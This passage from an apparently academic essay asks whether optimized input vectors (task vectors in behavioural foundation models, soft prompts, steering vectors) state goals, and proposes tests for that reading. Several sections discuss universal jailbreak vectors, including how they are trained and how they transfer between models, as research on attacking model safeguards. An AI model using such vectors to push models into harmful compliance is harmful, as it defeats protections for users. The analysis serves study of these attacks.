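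### Searching for a better vector

The formula for z_r doesn't always find the agent's best policy for a reward. Sikchi and colleagues kept the agent frozen and searched for a better vector by trying policies in the environment. This search is the closest counterpart to prompt tuning among agents. It adjusts a few hundred numbers instead of the millions of weights in the policy network.

They compared two search methods, both starting from z_r. LoLA samples vectors around the current one, runs the agent with each for a fixed number of steps, and moves toward those that earned more reward. ReLA trains a small network to correct the agent's estimates of future reward, then moves the vector up the slope of the corrected estimate. Across four kinds of agent and 64 simulated tasks, the searches improved performance by 10 to 40 percent within a few tens of episodes. LoLA was steadier, but it requires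 resetting the environment to any chosen situation, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

It would be easy to conclude that the search had found the vector that really states the task. But the agents in these experiments infer z_r by least squares, which means that z_r minimizes the average of

(r(s) − φ(s) · z)²

over the data. By this measure, no other vector describes the reward better. If a different vector earns more reward, it does so despite being a less accurate statement of the reward, or at best an equally accurate one. The best description of a task and the best means of getting the system to do it can therefore be different vectors.

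Part of the gap arises because the agent doesn't fully optimize the reward its vector denotes. When Sikchi and colleagues used only recorded data to search for a vector that earned more of the reconstructed reward φ(s) · z_r, two of the agents improved by about 10 to 15 percent. Searching with the true reward consistently worked even better, so errors in the reconstruction also contribute to the gap.

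A result by Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, explains how a wrong reward can lead to the right behaviour. They prove that the loss from optimizing a reconstructed reward instead of the true one is at most

‖ΔM‖ · ‖Δr‖,

where ΔM measures the difference between the visits made by the two optimal policies, and Δr is the largest error in the reward. The loss is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose an agent can reach any of three cells equally fast and stay there. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 10, and the reconstructed ones are 0, 5 and 6. The reconstruction is wrong by 4 in two cells, but the agent goes to the third cell either way.

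Tu and colleagues use this in a method called BLS, which needs no new practice in the environment. It divides the recorded situations into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, then adjusts z to reduce

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s) · z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s) · z) + λR(z).

The first two terms raise the reconstructed reward in G and lower it in N. R(z) measures how far the reconstructed rewards moved from the least-squares solution, and λ sets the penalty for moving. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, averaged over five kinds of features, the success rate was 35.1 percent with BLS and 28.7 percent with least squares. ReLA and LoLA reached 20.8 and 27.7 percent after 20 practice episodes per task. Both had improved on their starting vectors in Sikchi and colleagues' experiments, but here the reward was sparse, which probably provided too little information to guide a short search.

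The best λ depended on how common rewards were. When most situations earned some reward, staying close to the least-squares vector did no harm, but when few did, a small λ worked much better. The new vector reproduces the size of the rewards less accurately, but it may better separate the goal from everything else. Whether it is a worse statement of the task therefore depends on the task. For a task like "reach this place", separating the goal matters more than reproducing the size of the rewards.

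Tu and colleagues also compared BLS with an agent that receives the goal directly. With the same type of features, BLS succeeded 39.1 percent of the time and the goal-conditioned agent 37.7 percent, although the goal-conditioned agent did better on some manipulation tasks. An agent can evidently perform as well with a well-chosen vector as with an explicit goal, but two inputs with equal scores may still send the agent to different places in a new environment.

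The vector found by any of these searches still denotes the reward φ(s) · z, because training paired the two, and not the task used to select it. The difference is clear in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), which searches the same kind of space for a large collection of varied, effective behaviours. Each vector in the collection has its own reward, but it was selected partly because it produces behaviour unlike the others.

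### How far language models resemble these agents

The agents above were trained on vectors from the whole space that the search explores. Sikchi et al. and Tu et al. also project their vectors back onto a sphere during the search, so the result is always the kind of input the agent learned to use. A language model has been trained only with its token embeddings as input, and nothing in prompt tuning keeps the optimized vectors near them. In this respect an ordinary soft prompt is more like (40, −3) than like z.

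The resemblance is closer for text. Instruction training rewards a language model for doing what a written request asks, so "Answer in French." denotes an outcome much as a coordinate does. Radevski and colleagues' steering vectors also do this to some extent, because they were trained to imitate written instructions. The researchers drew each instruction at random from ten paraphrases, which should keep a vector from encoding one particular wording. An ordinary task soft prompt is trained only on correct answers, with no instruction to match.

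An experiment with a robot falls between the two cases. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tests soft prompts on π0.5, a frozen model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, using ten demonstrations of each of three simulated manipulation tasks. Vectors placed only at the start of the input succeeded 1.7 percent of the time. Vectors that also fed into the part of the model that produces movements did at least as well as a comparable version of LoRA on the two tasks the model could barely do already. On the third task, which the model could already do, the soft prompt overrode its existing skill, while LoRA improved it. Telling a competent agent what to do shouldn't override its skill, so the vectors must have changed how the robot moved, and perhaps also which task it pursued.

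### Tests for a goal reading

The grid suggests how to test whether a vector states a goal. Each of the following tests separates a goal from something else that could produce the same score:

- **New situations.** The system should pursue the same outcome from starting points unlike those used in optimization.
- **Obstacles.** When its usual route is blocked, the system should find another. For a language model, the tester could forbid the words it normally uses to answer.
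- **Removal of side effects.** A vector may change several things at once, and the score may depend on one that isn't part of the goal. If a jailbreak vector makes answers start with "Sure", the tester could prevent that opening and see whether the model still complies.
- **Agreement.** Vectors optimized separately for the same goal should lead to the same behaviour in situations that none of them has met. The vectors themselves may look different.
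- **Transfer.** Another model that can pursue the goal should respond to the vector in the same way, once the tester has allowed for differences in how the two models represent their inputs.
- **Combination.** The system should be able to pursue the goal alongside others, such as answering in French and in fewer than 50 words.
- **Replacement.** A written description of the goal should produce similar behaviour when it takes the vector's place.

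Each test needs a comparison with a goal the system certainly has. The grid agent would fail the obstacle test even with a valid goal. If a block at (3, 2) stood between the agent and (4, 2), the agent would stop at (2, 2) and push east forever. This is a weakness of the agent, so it would count against every goal equally. For a language model, the natural comparison is a written instruction.

The learned goal spaces do fairly well on two of these tests because their designers trained for them. In *P-BFM* (2026), a humanoid robot receives a vector that specifies what to do, while a separate part of the agent uses perception to adapt the movement to the ground. The same vector therefore works across different terrains without further training. *CrossBFM* (2026) builds one space of behaviours for humanoids with different bodies, a counterpart to transfer between models. The evidence on agreement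 is incomplete. In the simpler simulated bodies, Sikchi and colleagues' two search methods found clearly different vectors that scored similarly after 300 episodes. Comparing how the vectors' rewards φ(s) · z rank a range of situations could help show whether they denote the same goal.

### Moving soft prompts between models

Most evidence on transfer between language models is discouraging at first sight. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, trained five-vector prompts to make models complete facts such as a person's birthplace, then moved them unchanged between BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. These are the results for the base versions, whose vectors have the same size:

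| Input to the receiving model | Accuracy on RoBERTa (%) | Accuracy on BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the other model | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nearest tokens to those vectors | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| Handwritten prompt | 20.5 | 30.6 |
| Vectors trained for the receiving model | 46.2 | 50.6 |

*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) had concluded that replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens does not solve the problem. These figures largely support that conclusion, since the tokens do much worse than a handwritten prompt. But what little the tokens contain does transfer to other models. They scored only 12.9 and 13.5 percent on the models they came from, so their scores dropped little on others.

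The failure of the raw vectors can be explained without reference to meaning. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that a change to a model's internal numbers can fail to transfer even between two networks that compute the same function. In a minimal example, each network stores two numbers about its input. The first network outputs its first number. The second stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs its second number. The two networks give the same output for every input, but adding (1, 0) to the stored numbers raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

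When a random rotation relates the two networks, the strongest attack on one is as likely to help the other as to harm it. The effect on the second network averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times the effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6 percent. A vector that does nothing in another model may therefore still have a meaning in the coordinates of the model it was optimized on, so a failed transfer alone isn't evidence that the vector is meaningless.

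Gupta and colleagues also trained universal jailbreaks of 80 vectors and tried them on other language models with vectors of the same size. They attacked eight models, five times each. The attacks mostly did not increase harmful answers from the other models, though they could transfer between models whose internal representations were closely aligned.

A fairer test first translates between the two embedding spaces. Wu and colleagues do this without training on the task in the receiving model. They describe each vector v by its cosines with the embeddings of up to 8,192 tokens that both models share,

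(cos(v, a₁), cos(v, a₂), …, cos(v, aₖ)),

and search the second model for a vector with the same pattern of cosines. This worked much better than the alternatives they tried, including a trained network for converting the vectors. Combining prompts from several source models improved the results further, probably because it averaged out what was specific to each. Some of what a soft prompt encodes about a task therefore has a counterpart in other models, which is what one would expect if it had some meaning independent of the model.

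Methods that train a converter are harder to interpret. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, moved soft prompts between models with a learned projection, and found that a prompt could also work on similar tasks without further training. *Don't Start Over* (2026) uses a trained adapter to move soft prompts personalized to individual users when a company changes its language model. If a converter is trained on the task's answers, some of the skill may come from the converter rather than the prompt. Ruling this out would require testing the converter on prompts for tasks it was not trained on.

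Soft prompts sometimes transfer between closely related models without conversion, as with the detection prompts that slightly improved a newer Qwen model. But Kongsomjit and colleagues take it as given that prompts generally don't transfer, so they assume their translator would need retraining for each model.

### How three kinds of vectors do

The table applies the seven tests to vectors from earlier experiments. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed ran the test.

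| Test | Task soft prompt | Universal jailbreak vector | Crammed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New situations | Passes on new examples of the same task | Passes on unseen requests of the same kind | Fails: the model recites the text but can't otherwise use it |
| Obstacles | Untested | Untested | Fails: an early wrong token usually ruins the rest |
| Removal of side effects | Partly tested: a prefix can gain by favouring the commonest answer | Untested | Fails: undoing the damage to other abilities also stops the recitation |
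| Agreement | Similar scores from different starts; behaviour in new situations untested | Success varies between runs; behaviour in new situations untested | Same text from nearly unrelated directions; behaviour in new situations untested |
| Transfer | Raw vectors mostly fail; translated ones do better | Raw vectors mostly fail, except between closely aligned models | Untested |
| Combination | Passes for vectors trained to match instructions; otherwise untested | Works alongside a request; otherwise untested | Fails: accuracy on other tasks drops |
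| Replacement | Partial: descriptions recover some of the gain | Untested | Untested |

The strongest evidence for reading optimized vectors as goals is that they can be combined. Radevski and colleagues trained their joining vector only on pairs of behaviours, but it also worked with three at once, for instance a language, a length and a format. This would be hard to explain if each vector merely triggered a fixed pattern of output. However, their vectors started as instructions, so the result may not carry over to soft prompts trained on correct answers.

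Replacing the soft prompts with a written instruction gives a more mixed result. In the object-detection experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, the best soft prompts raised the score from 10.8 to 14.7, and the instruction that the model wrote while using them recovered a little under half of that gain. The true share may be higher, because the researchers used the test data to choose the position of the soft prompts, which inflates the 14.7. The rest of the gain may come from knowledge that is hard to put into words, or from adjustments to the model that aren't part of any goal.

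The missing tests for universal jailbreak vectors would be easy to run. A tester with access to the weights could block the compliant opening, add an unrelated instruction about format, or compare two separately trained vectors on ordinary questions. If one vector made the model more compliant in general and the other made it ramble, the two would not represent the same goal, even if their success rates were similar.

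Crammed vectors are the clearest case of an input that works without specifying a goal. Tarasov and colleagues describe their effect as "brittle steering". A system that aimed to recite a passage would try to return to it after a mistake, but a model with a crammed vector doesn't.

One of Nordby's tasks could serve as an obstacle test for soft prompts, though he designed it for another purpose. The model sees a small grid with blocked cells and must output the moves from A to B, or report that no route exists. The vectors also receive the number of wasted and invalid moves to include. A tester could train the vectors on open grids and then block some cells. If the model went around the blocked cells, "get to B" would be a good description of what the vectors made it do. If it repeated the moves that had worked on open grids, the vectors would have taught it a habit.

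### When goal talk predicts behaviour

There is a serious case for a lower standard, under which we can say a system has a goal whenever that description predicts what it will do, regardless of its inputs or training. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a position of this kind, which he called the intentional stance. We predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, and we have no good reason to stop just because the word "win" doesn't appear in its code.

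The argument works well for several of the vectors above. If we say that an agent with the vector z seeks situations where φ(s) · z is high, we can calculate where it should go from a new starting point. If we say that a model with a certain steering vector aims to answer in French, we can predict the language of its replies to thousands of questions and what will happen when we add a length limit. Even for an ordinary soft prompt, the description "sort these reviews by sentiment" lets us predict most of the model's labels on reviews it hasn't seen. We couldn't make these predictions from a list of the vector's numbers without running the model.

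But a goal description justified by its predictions is reliable only for the cases it predicts correctly. "Reach the east edge" is a good description of the grid agent given (40, −3), as long as the grid isn't made wider. "Rank by merit" might predict nearly all the decisions of Khashabi and colleagues' imaginary résumé prompt but fail for the applicants the prompt treats unfairly. The tests above are still needed to show where the predictions fail.

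Predictive success also supports a claim about the system more than a claim about the vector. "The model now tries to comply" may predict how a model responds to new requests under a universal attack. The same description may also work under Dubey and colleagues' random noise, though nobody would say that each random draw specifies the goal of compliance. Like the noise, an optimized vector could leave the model to follow the request, which already contains the goal. To show that the vector itself specifies a goal, one must show that changing it changes the goal predictably. Training makes this true of z in the learned goal spaces, and it is nearly true of Radevski and colleagues' vectors for different languages. Nobody has yet shown it for universal jailbreak vectors.
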